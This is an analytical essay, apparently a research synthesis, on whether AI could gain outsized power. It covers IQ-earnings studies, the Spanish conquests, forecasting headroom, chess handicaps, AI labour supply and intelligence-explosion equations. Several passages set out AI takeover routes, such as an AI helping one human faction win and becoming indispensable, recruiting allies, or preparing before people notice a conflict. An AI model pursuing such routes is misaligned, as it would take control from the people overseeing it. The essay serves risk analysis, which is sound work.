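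Military records in the Nordic countries give more detail, because for decades most young men there took a cognitive test when they were called up, and researchers can compare their scores with what they earned in middle age. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, did this for 59,000 Swedish men. Ability rose with earnings up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, which is 15 points above average on an IQ scale. The highest earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. Linköping University (2023), summarising the study, adds that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability.

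In Finland and Norway, by contrast, ability rose fastest among the highest earners, according to a study by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö of more than 350,000 men in each country, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). The top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation above men with median earnings. Nobody has fully explained why Sweden is different. In all three countries, however, the best-paid men scored only about one standard deviation above the middle, so the disagreement matters less than it seems to.

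In an early draft of *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) found that the average cognitive ability score of the top 1% of earners among Finnish men was around the 80th percentile. In a group of 100,000 men, about 20,000 would score higher than that, but only 1,000 can be in the top 1% of earners, so at least 19,000 would be cleverer than the average top earner without being top earners. Terviö also found that scores on a test of traits such as self-confidence and motivation to lead were related to earnings in much the same way as cognitive ability.

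Chief executives have more direct power than most high earners, since they decide what thousands of other people work on. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2014) compared the heads of Swedish companies with the rest of the population, using test results and height at age 18. The chief executives of large companies were in the top 5% for these traits but the top 0.2% for pay, so 25 people have traits that good for every person with pay that high. The traits explained less than a quarter of the pay gap between chief executives and the population. In the published version, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe such traits as apparently "necessary but not sufficient" for getting to the top.

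Political office is even closer to the kind of power at issue. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) covers over 200,000 people who stood for local or national office in Sweden between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won seats. Its measures of ability include army assessments of IQ and leadership potential, and an estimate of earning ability. On average, elected councillors scored higher than unsuccessful candidates, mayors higher than councillors, and members of parliament highest of all. Politicians also scored higher than their siblings, so a privileged family does not explain the whole pattern. But mayors and members of parliament were about as able as people in other elite occupations, so many equally able people held no political office.

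Among people with similar rights and a shared culture, intelligence is a moderate advantage. Grace notes that Mensa, a society for people with very high IQs, is not a major force in the world. She also suspects that the people who gain most from their intelligence often do so by displaying it, as comedians and novelists do, and that engineers and scientists, who use it to make decisions about the world, less often become rich and famous. This difference may exist only because some professions give huge rewards to a few stars.

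### Do people differ enough for this to matter?

Someone who believes in the power of superintelligence can accept all these figures and still say they reveal very little about it. Bostrom, following the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, holds that the difference in intelligence between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between a human and a mouse, and even Davis agrees. If people are all nearly equal in intelligence, other things such as luck and family will decide who gets ahead, even if a much larger gap in intelligence would be decisive.

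Grace replies that people often differ enormously in what they can do, and uses chess as an example. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results. If one player's rating is D points below another's, the weaker player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Grace puts the gap between the best and worst human chess players at about 2,000 rating points. At that gap, the weaker player could expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. The gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800 rating points, so the human range could be as large as that gap, or larger. The history of computer chess also suggests that the human range is wide, since programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not reach the world champion's level until 1997.

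Chess shows that human performance can vary widely, but is less informative about intelligence because grandmasters have practised for many years, and two people of equal general ability may have played thousands more or fewer games. Grace's figure for random play also comes from guesses on a website for chess enthusiasts. Even if people differ greatly in ability, no human is a million times faster than another or can make ten thousand copies of themselves.

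The human data are therefore most useful for judging AI systems that are somewhat better than the best people. They suggest that such a system would not gain great power through its intelligence alone. Research on Finnish inventors, cited by Terviö, gives a slight reason to expect more from very high ability. About 7% of men with the top score on a visual reasoning test had become inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. But this trend steepens only a little at the top of the human range, and neither it nor the other human data can show what would happen with far more capable systems.

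### A few hundred conquerors

Small groups have sometimes gained enormous power quickly, and people who worry about AI often cite the Spanish conquests in the Americas. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a history textbook. Two years later he took Tenochtitlán, the capital of the Aztec empire, which ruled millions of people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men.

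Technology was part of the reason. The Spanish had steel weapons and armour, guns, horses and ocean-going ships, and the armies they met had never fought cavalry. But sixteen horses were too few to occupy an empire, and the Spanish could still be killed.

They also had earlier conquests to learn from. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands and several Caribbean islands, and Pizarro had the example of Cortés, who had taken the Aztec ruler Montezuma hostage. Atahualpa had no similar history to draw on when he went to meet Pizarro. An AI system could study records of past conquests, even though it would have no experience of its own.

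Local allies did much of the fighting. Tlaxcala, a rival of the Aztecs, and other peoples who resented Aztec rule sent tens of thousands of soldiers, so the figure of 600 men greatly understates the force that took Tenochtitlán. Forming these alliances was an achievement, but the allies did not get what they had hoped for. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* recounts that Cortés asserted Spanish authority over the groups that had helped him. An AI that sought power might likewise not need an army of robots if it could help one human faction defeat another and become indispensable to the winner.

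Smallpox also helped the Spanish, though neither side had planned it. It killed thousands of people in Tenochtitlán and left the Aztec army much weaker, and the textbook gives it as much weight in the victory as Spanish arms and strategy. Some people think the epidemics make the conquests almost useless as a precedent, because a society that has lost much of its population and many of its leaders can hardly organise a defence. Others point to Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the same period, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and no help from new diseases. But ships with cannon could attack and supply these ports, and Albuquerque did not take over the large empires inland.

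There is no reason to think that the Spanish were more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas. Their advantages came from what their society had accumulated, from alliances and from luck. The conquests are therefore good evidence that a group can gain outsized power from a small starting share of the world's resources, and that it can win without being stronger than everyone else combined, but not that the more intelligent side wins. They were also among the most successful expeditions of their time, and others failed. Of the roughly 300 men who landed in Florida with Pánfilo de Narváez in 1528, only four reached Mexico.

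The weaker side also does better when it has time to learn. Japan was far behind in military technology when American warships arrived in 1853. Over the following decades its rulers bought and copied foreign ships, guns and factories, and the country kept its independence. The Aztecs had only two years between Cortés's arrival and the fall of their capital.

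## How much better than human thinking can thinking get where power is at stake?

Evidence about people covers only the human range of ability. A far more capable mind would benefit from its extra ability only at tasks that can be done better than the best humans do them. Grace guesses that the tasks that matter for power leave a lot of room for improvement, but treats this as an open question.

### Which tasks have headroom?

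Grace's examples show how much the answer varies.

| What limits performance | Example | Headroom |
|---|---|---|
| People can already play perfectly | Noughts and crosses | None |
| Existing designs capture most of the value | Forks | Little |
| Tiny unknowns grow into large errors | Weather forecasts | Little at long range |
| A rival is also trying to win | Lawsuits | A lot, unless the rival improves too |
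| Thinking takes up most of the time | Some scientific research | A lot |
| Human brains use clumsy methods | Mental arithmetic | A lot |

Grace thinks forks are already about 95% as good as they can be. Even if a machine thought of improvements twice as fast as human designers, it could not make a fork twice as good.

Weather forecasting has little room to improve, for a different reason. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until they make the forecast useless. If those errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend useful forecasts by only about 20 days, and better thinking alone would not provide those measurements. Long plans that depend on how many people will react may have the same problem.

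In a contest, an improvement is valuable as long as it puts one side ahead. But if AI prosecutors and AI defence lawyers are equally brilliant, trials may end much as they do now. Outsized power means a large share of control, so it depends on who has the better AI as well as on how good AI can get.

Faster thinking helps most in projects where thinking takes up most of the time. A mind that thought instantly would finish a project ten times sooner if thinking took up 90% of the time, but would save only a tenth of the time if thinking took up 10%. Grace expects medicine to be one of the fields where faster thinking helps less.

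### Capability, power and irreducible error

The best-known argument that headroom is small comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They think the word "intelligence" confuses the debate, and prefer to talk about *capability* and *power*, defining power as the ability to modify one's environment. Like Grace, they trace the power of modern people to better knowledge and tools, including AI, rather than better brains. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, as AI Impacts does.

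They expect AI to become more capable indefinitely, but think people can stop this capability from turning into dangerous power, for example by giving each system access only to what its task requires. Their definition of power is closest to power over nature, so it doesn't address who would have the larger share of control if everyone had better tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far outperform people at most real-world tasks. They agree that chess programs beat people so easily because people are slow, but they argue that few important tasks need such speed. When a task does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole. In slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan adds that writing has intrinsic limits and that medical research is limited by knowledge, and he concludes that most tasks are not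 like chess.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is forecasting. Many events are partly random, so even the best possible forecaster would make some errors, called the *irreducible error*. They think trained people are already close to this limit. They therefore predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than such people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

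A calculation shows why there may be little to gain. The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first part is the irreducible error. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, a perfect forecaster says 0.7 and can expect a score of 0.21. Someone who says 0.6 can expect 0.22, which is only 0.01 worse.

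### Is the human level a ceiling?

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that expects very rapid AI progress, accepts that forecasting has some irreducible error but argues that there is no reason to assume humans have reached that limit. The best forecaster in a city of a million people will probably beat the best in a village of a hundred, and someone elsewhere will beat both. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed like the limit, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and the forecasting website Metaculus found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. The reply also argues that evolution did not select people for forecasting accuracy. It concedes, however, that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may not have much room for improvement.

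In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the limit they meant can change. Better polls, for example, make elections easier to forecast, and people can learn to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasting, unlike chess, needs little computation, so expert teams with simple tools can get almost all the accuracy that the available information allows.

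But information can matter much more than judgement. Suppose that two thirds of the events that seem to have a probability of 0.7 really have a probability of 0.9, the rest have a probability of 0.3, and good private polls would show which are which. A forecaster with the polls can expect to improve their average score from 0.21 to 0.13. That improvement is eight times as large as the one from correctly saying 0.7 instead of 0.6 without the polls. An AI that finds and reads far more than a team of experts could therefore forecast much better than the team, unless the team has the same AI.

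Much of the dispute is thus about whether people with AI are the right comparison. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that this comparison makes Narayanan and Kapoor right almost by definition, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people who use it. By about 2013, a person had nothing useful to add to the strongest chess program, although the former world champion Garry Kasparov had long argued that the two together would beat the program alone. The article also cites protein structure prediction, where human accuracy levelled off at about 40%, for reasons other than speed, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

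Someone who adds nothing to a chess program's moves can still own the program and collect the prize. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about how much room there is to improve on human thinking and still be right that people will keep most of the power, provided people keep control of their AI tools.

### AI against the best human forecasters

In the latest results, the best AI forecasters are about as good as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, a statistically significant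 margin.

Results are similar on ForecastBench, a test that includes questions from prediction markets. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, was among the first AI systems to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

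However, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the problem with the comparison and planned a new round of human predictions for autumn 2026.

Market prices are harder to beat. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of August 2026. At least 442 scored worse than the market price they had received with the question, and none beat it by more than luck could explain across so many tests. The AI system described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) also did worse than market prices on its own, but combining its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone, so it must have picked up something the market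 had missed.

These results do not settle the dispute, because both sides can accept that AI would catch up with people but disagree about what happens next. AI should stay roughly level with expert teams if forecasting is close to its ceiling, and soon pull clearly ahead if it is not. The AI team's score against the professionals improved only from −1.25 in spring 2026 to −0.26 in summer, but one season is too short to reveal a ceiling.

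### Small edges that compound

Even a tiny advantage in forecasting can be worth a lot if the forecaster can use it repeatedly. Suppose a bettor has a 55% chance of winning each of a long series of even-money bets. Staking everything each time would soon lead to ruin. The Kelly rule, which maximises long-run growth, is to stake the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, here 10% of the bettor's current fortune. Each win then multiplies the fortune by 1.1 and each loss multiplies it by 0.9. A typical run of 1,000 bets has 550 wins and 450 losses, and multiplies the fortune by:

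1.1^550 × 0.9^450 ≈ 150

The bettor still has about a 6% chance of ending up with less than they started with. The edge behind this growth barely shows up in a forecasting test, where correctly saying 55% instead of 50% improves the expected Brier score only from 0.25 to 0.2475.

Some AI forecasters may already be making money this way. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) reports meeting a company founder whose AI had supposedly turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Alexander, who also worked on the AI Futures Project's reply, believes the story. With the 55% edge, this would take about 2,200 bets, or roughly ten a day. The AI would only need to be slightly better than the people on the other side of its bets. But founders whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about it at conferences, so stories like this may overstate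 how often such systems succeed.

Such growth cannot continue forever. Someone has to take the other side of each bet, and a bettor with $2 billion moves prices much more than one with $35. Rivals may also build similar systems. And some of the decisions that matter most for power, such as whether to start a war, are rare, so a small edge is worth more in trading or advertising, where it can be used thousands of times, than in a single confrontation.

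### Playing without a knight

Chess offers a way to measure how far skill can make up for a lack of resources, because the stronger player can start without some of their pieces. In 2020, the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against Komodo, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, which began each game without a knight. Smerdon won 5 points to 1.

Komodo's rating was roughly a thousand points higher than the grandmaster's, although ratings for people and programs are not strictly comparable. Under the Elo formula, a player facing that gap can expect to score about one point in 317 games. A knight is usually worth 3 of the 39 points of material that each side has besides its king, so removing about 8% of Komodo's material was enough to turn a hopeless match for the grandmaster into an easy one.

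Smaller handicaps may not be enough for a human to win. In 2016, Komodo gave the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura advantages such as an extra pawn and still won their four-game match by 2.5 to 1.5. Skill can also make up for more than the Smerdon match suggests. Versions of a newer program, Leela Chess Zero, trained for handicap games, have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight. How much missing material skill can make up for depends on how good the opponent is and how long they have to think.

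An AI that started with 0.1% of the world's resources would be much further behind than a chess player missing a knight. A player with only a king cannot win, however brilliant they are. But in an open-ended conflict, the weaker side has options that chess doesn't allow, such as earning more resources, inventing a new weapon, recruiting allies as Cortés did, or preparing before anyone else realises there is a conflict.

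Chess gives the stronger side more options than real conflicts do. Both players can see the whole board, and the rules are exact, so a program can calculate far ahead. Real opponents can keep secrets, call for help, change the rules or unplug the computer. They can also keep the situation simple, as a chess player who is a knight ahead usually does by exchanging pieces, because a simpler position gives a more skilled opponent fewer chances. Davis's proposal to run power grids and nuclear weapons with conventional programs would limit a clever opponent in much the same way.

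### Mathematical proofs

In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the problem that the AI in Davis's example used up a galaxy working on. The mathematician found the proof, which extends to a more general version of the hypothesis, while working with the company's AI, Claude. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily summary of AI news, also lists a separate proof of the general version, announced the same day, that people found without AI. If that proof is also correct, the result was not beyond human reach.

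Grace offers a way to interpret such successes. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9, but nobody can solve a 10. An AI that can solve a 10 is then ahead of all humans combined, even if it is only slightly better than the best mathematician. A small lead in ability can therefore bring a large advantage when success depends on one hard idea. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, depended on the combined work of many people.

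### Does this success carry over to strategy?

A computer can quickly check each step of a proof written in a formal language, so an AI can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. A strategist may wait years to find out whether a plan worked, and even then the result may have been luck.

The forecasting example shows how much harder it is to learn from noisy results. If one forecaster says 0.7 and another says 0.6 for events whose true probability is 0.7, it would take about 340 forecasts before the first forecaster's lead was typically twice its standard error, a common threshold for statistical significance. A chess program can play 340 games against itself very quickly, but no country holds that many national elections in a century.

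Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will often have to learn about society by experimenting on people and organisations, and that societies will not and should not let it scale up these experiments quickly. The AI Futures Project replies that future AI systems may need much less experience to learn the same amount. Teenagers can learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, whereas self-driving cars took decades to develop. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, from which a more efficient learner might discover a lot about people.

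Progress in forecasting suggests that some ability carries over to areas where feedback is noisy. In about a year, AI systems went from far behind Metaculus's professional forecasters to nearly level with them. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he had doubted language models could produce original insights, but changed his mind partly because they began to solve important open problems in mathematics. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he may have an interest in this conclusion, but the tournament results also support it.

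Forecasting tournaments test only part of strategy, however. The organisers choose the questions, while a strategist must also work out which questions to ask and think of moves that nobody else has considered. The evidence is also weakest for distant events. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest time horizons.

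AI could still change strategy without being wiser than the best people. Alexander asked one AI forecaster how likely it was that Americans would get half as many colds by 2040. It drew on 212 sources and estimated 7%, while a human superforecaster put the chance at 5–10%. The AI's forecast was not obviously more accurate, but it took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, an organisation could get an expert forecast for thousands of decisions it now makes by guesswork.

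## How much new cognitive labour would AI supply, and how fast?

Cheap expert forecasts are a small example of the change Grace describes in the 2026 essay on cognitive labour. The essay's narrower claim about AI and power has four parts: thinking will become far more plentiful and much cheaper; it can be distributed very unequally, because it is no longer tied to human brains; there will be a great many new AI agents; and their values are unknown and may be unlike human ones.

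Grace compares the new supply of thinking to the start of farming, because people have so far relied on the thinking that occurs naturally in human heads and are now starting to produce it on purpose. The old arrangement had the advantage that everyone is born with one brain's worth of thinking. A chief executive may indirectly control a million times as much, but ordinary people keep part of their own and use it to follow politics, bargain and look after their interests. This will be harder if their opponents have vastly more thinking available.

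Grace thinks each of the four changes would probably not cause human extinction by itself. The danger comes from their combination, if most of the new labour goes to the new agents. The size of the danger depends first on how much new labour there will be.

### How many workers could the world's chips run?

A simple formula gives the supply of AI labour in full-time human workers:

workers = (C / c) × h × s × q

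Here C is the available computing power and c is the amount one AI agent needs, so C / c is the number of agents that can run at once. The other terms are an agent's working hours (h), speed (s) and quality of work (q), each relative to a human employee's.

Li and Bye (2026), of the AI trends research group Epoch AI, estimated how many AI agents there could be and how long they could work, but not their speed or quality, in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. Shortages of a special kind of memory limit how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so they used projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 to estimate the number of chips. They then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as someone with a 40-hour week.

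| Models used | Agents running at once | Full-time workers with the same total hours |
|---|---|---|
| The most capable | About 33–167 million | 140–700 million |
| A cheaper one, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

The two rows differ so much because cheaper models need far less computing power per agent. The chipmaker Nvidia says one of its GB300 chips can run 57.5 agents at once, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. If Li and Bye used a similar figure for DeepSeek, their estimate implies about 33 million such chips. Each chip could then run only about one to five agents using the most capable models.

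The type of work also affects how much labour AI can supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, Nvidia's newest chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they all ran the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. It put the total at 20 billion tokens a second for short requests but only 500 million for long ones. Output falls on long requests because the model has to read a stored record of all the previous tokens to write each new one, and that record is very long for an agent halfway through a long programming job. At 35 tokens a second each, 500 million tokens a second would support about 14 million agents. That is fewer than Li and Bye's lowest figure, but this estimate covers only about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and Li and Bye include chips produced through the end of 2027.

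These figures apply only if all the chips run agents, but companies also use chips to train new models and run experiments. If only 20% of the chips ran agents, the range for the most capable models would fall to 28–140 million full-time workers, and it would no longer be clear that AI would work more hours than American knowledge workers.

The speed and quality of AI work could greatly raise or lower the estimate. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person, but produces usable work only a tenth of the time, supplies one worker's labour. If half its work is usable, it supplies five workers' labour. This calculation assumes that more agents can make up for lower quality, which is reasonable for answering customers' letters but much less so for a problem that needs one very hard idea.

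### How fast is the supply growing?

The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6 times, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Newer chips are better suited to running agents than their arithmetic speed suggests, partly because they move data in and out of memory faster. One test replays recorded programming sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve without any of them waiting too long, according to Nvidia. In that test, Nvidia's GB300 ran 57.5 agents, while its older H200 chip ran only 1.4.

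At that pace, the supply would grow about 97-fold in three years, so labour equal to that of 10 million people would grow to that of nearly a billion. Human populations cannot grow nearly as fast, and Grace points out that extra people also increase the demand for thinking.

The total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, by Epoch AI's estimate, but that pace may not last. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that, after a surge in 2023, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total must eventually slow to match it, and any faster growth in AI labour will have to come from better use of the chips.

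| Growth in capacity per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|
| 4.6 times, the latest figure for running agents | 97 times |
| 3.4 times, Epoch AI's projection from May 2026 | 39 times |
| 2.5 times, the recent growth in chip sales | 16 times |

Even the slowest of these rates would be extraordinary for a labour force. The labour should also get cheaper. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology in history.

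Computing capacity supplies labour only if someone uses it. In May, Epoch AI found signs that token use was growing about tenfold a year, which would soon lead to a shortage of chips. In October, Li and Bye thought a glut was also possible. If the leading AI companies' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But at current prices, paid work on 20% of the projected computing power would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion. Unless demand grows faster than it has so far, prices will have to fall or many of the chips will do something other than paid work.

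Some professions have adopted AI very quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In 6% of the August preprints, mathematicians credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

### Who has the new labour?

Computing power is already distributed very unequally. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A few companies own much of this computing power. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

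AI use is also unequal. Epoch AI estimates from reports of token use at Meta that the company's employees generated an average of around a million tokens each per day. If everyone on Earth had an equal share of what Nvidia's newest chips could produce at the end of 2025, each person would get about 63,000 tokens a day for requests of similar length, roughly a fifteenth of the Meta average.

A shortage of chips would probably widen these gaps. Epoch AI expects that it would raise the price of the best models and that everyday users would move to smaller ones. The smaller models might soon be as good as today's best, but their users would still be at a disadvantage against anyone who could afford better. A lobbying group that ran a million agents day and night would get 168 million hours of work a week, about as much as if half the population of the United States each gave it an hour a week.

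This supports Grace's point about unequal distribution. But so far the people and companies that own or rent the chips have most of the new labour, so they get most of any power it brings.

### Many workers or fast ones?

The estimates above count hours of work, but a much faster mind would do more in each hour. At a million times human speed, it would do about 114 years of human thinking in an hour. Davis thinks such speed would only save time, and MIRI replies that saving time is the advantage.

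A million people who each think for an hour also do 114 years of thinking in total, but none of them can build on a result that another reaches only at the end of the hour. They can match the single fast mind only on work that divides into independent parts.

Today's AI labour is much more like a crowd of workers than one very fast thinker. People speak at roughly three tokens a second, so an agent that writes 35 tokens a second is only about ten times as fast as someone talking. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips can write about 400,000 tokens a second in total by serving many users at once. It cannot put all that output into one train of thought, because the model has to choose each token based on the earlier ones.

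Reading is faster because the model can process a whole document in parallel. Epoch AI's calculations imply that such a rack could read about 6,000 words in a few thousandths of a second. A person would need about 25 minutes, so the rack would be hundreds of thousands of times faster. AI systems therefore come much closer to the imagined speed when reading than when reasoning through a long series of steps.

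The million-fold figure is based on the physical limits of machines, so it describes what might be possible rather than what current designs do. In Bostrom's terms, the present growth in labour is a step towards collective superintelligence, and much less towards speed superintelligence.

### When AI improves AI

AI labour could grow much faster than the number of chips if AI systems used some of it to design better AI. This is the idea behind the intelligence explosion, and Bostrom describes it with an equation:

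rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, whether by people or AI systems. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve, so it rises if the easy discoveries run out. How fast the system improves depends on how both change as it gets better.

Suppose a system's intelligence, I, starts at 1 and at first improves at a rate of 1 a year. Research effort may stay constant if people do all the research, but it may grow in proportion to I if the system does it.

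| Effort | Difficulty | Rate of improvement | I after 6 months | I after 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 1 (steady) | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Grows with I | Constant | I (exponential) | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Grows with I | Falls as 1 / I | I² (explosive) | 2.0 | 12 |
| Grows with I | Rises as I² | 1 / I (slowing) | 1.4 | 1.7 |

In the explosive case, intelligence becomes infinite after exactly a year, which cannot happen in reality. In one of Bostrom's own examples, it becomes infinite after 18 months. As MIRI points out, Bostrom offers the equations only as illustrations, and says that improvement would become harder as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner.

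In the last row of the table, the system does all its own research and gets better at it, yet progress slows down because the problems get harder faster than the system improves. Grace made a similar point in 2022, arguing that technology has long helped people improve technology, so the existence of a feedback loop does not show that it is fast.

It is also hard to tell early on which case applies. After six months, the four systems in the table are still fairly close together, and real measurements of intelligence would be much less exact than these numbers.

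However, the argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. MIRI prefers a version by the philosopher David Chalmers, which starts from programming. If people can build systems that program better than they do, those systems may build even better programmers, and other reasoning abilities may improve along with programming. MIRI leaves open whether these improvements would cascade or keep stalling, and whether other abilities would keep up. To illustrate what such reasoning can predict, MIRI imagines a Sumerian merchant who sees, soon after the invention of writing, that ideas help people find more ideas. The merchant could correctly predict that knowledge would grow faster and faster, but not what people would discover or when.

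Feedback becomes important only once AI does much of the research. Doubling AI's contribution raises total research effort by 10% if AI supplies 10% of it, and by 90% if AI supplies 90%.

AI's part in AI research is growing very quickly. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. A year at that rate would multiply use by about 4,000, which cannot go on for long because the world's capacity to run agents is growing only a few-fold a year. The figure also measures use rather than output, and researchers may get far less than twice as much done with twice as many tokens. In terms of Bostrom's equation, it is good evidence that optimisation power is rising but no evidence about recalcitrance.

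Results are a better guide to whether progress is speeding up. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, set a record on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, scoring higher than an earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. AI-assisted research may be part of the reason, but so may Anthropic's spending on computing, which is growing about fourfold a year.

### Could computing power hold it back?

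AI systems that do research need to test their ideas, often by training models, and the chips that run these systems cannot run experiments at the same time. Suppose that over three years the supply of AI labour grows 97-fold and raw computing power grows about 18-fold, or 2.6-fold a year. If each new idea needs a fixed amount of computing power to test, research can speed up only about 18-fold, and most of the extra ideas will wait to be tested. If better thinking can partly replace experiments, the gain will be larger. For example, if the pace of research is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power, research will speed up about 41-fold.

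The leading companies have so far partly avoided this limit by taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power about fourfold a year, faster than the industry as a whole. They can't outgrow the industry indefinitely. If a company had a tenth of the world's computing power and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would have all of it in about five years, and could then grow only as fast as the total.

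Electricity is another constraint. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that by January 2026 the world's AI chips already needed about twice as much power as New York City. Research outside computing faces further delays because laboratories and factories take time to build.

The main reply is that AI researchers could find ways to do more with the same chips. A discovery that halves the computing power an agent needs immediately doubles the number of agents that existing chips can run, without a new factory or power station. Such discoveries are already common enough that Epoch AI expects small, cheap models to match today's best ones quickly. If AI can make more such discoveries through small experiments, a shortage of chips will slow an intelligence explosion much less than the calculation above suggests, but if the important ones need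 very large training runs, the number of chips will determine its speed.

### Is the quantity still an open question?

In 2022, Grace objected that the usual case for AI risk left out how much new thinking AI would supply. AI systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, whereas systems that together were as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. Grace also described a reassuring possibility, in which AI at first does a tiny fraction of the world's thinking and takes several decades to do most of it. By then, people would have long experience of dealing with its attempts to gain power.

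The recent estimates make such a slow transition look less likely. Suppose AI does 1% of all thinking, people do the rest, and the amount people do stays constant. AI would do half of all thinking once its labour had grown 99-fold, which would take about three years at 4.6-fold annual growth and five years at 2.5-fold. It would take 25 years only if growth fell to 20% a year.

There are now good reasons to expect AI to supply a very large amount of new labour, at least in hours. Its quality is much less certain, since an hour of an agent's work may be worth far more or far less than an hour of a person's.

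In the 2022 objection, Grace also asked how much of the labour would serve AI systems' own goals, and how much of that would go towards gaining power. The supply estimates don't measure these shares, but they imply that even a small fraction could be a lot of labour. One thousandth of Li and Bye's range for the most capable models would be 140,000 to 700,000 full-time workers, compared with about 100,000 people on the Manhattan Project.

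## What do AI agents add that AI tools do not?

A large supply of cognitive labour gives power to whoever directs it. If a bank uses a million AI systems to answer questions, its managers choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers, so they gain any power that results. Grace (2026) points out that thinking does not "float around on its own". AI systems can gain power from this labour only if they direct some of it themselves, which is why Grace's claim is about agents as well as labour.

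### What an agent can do

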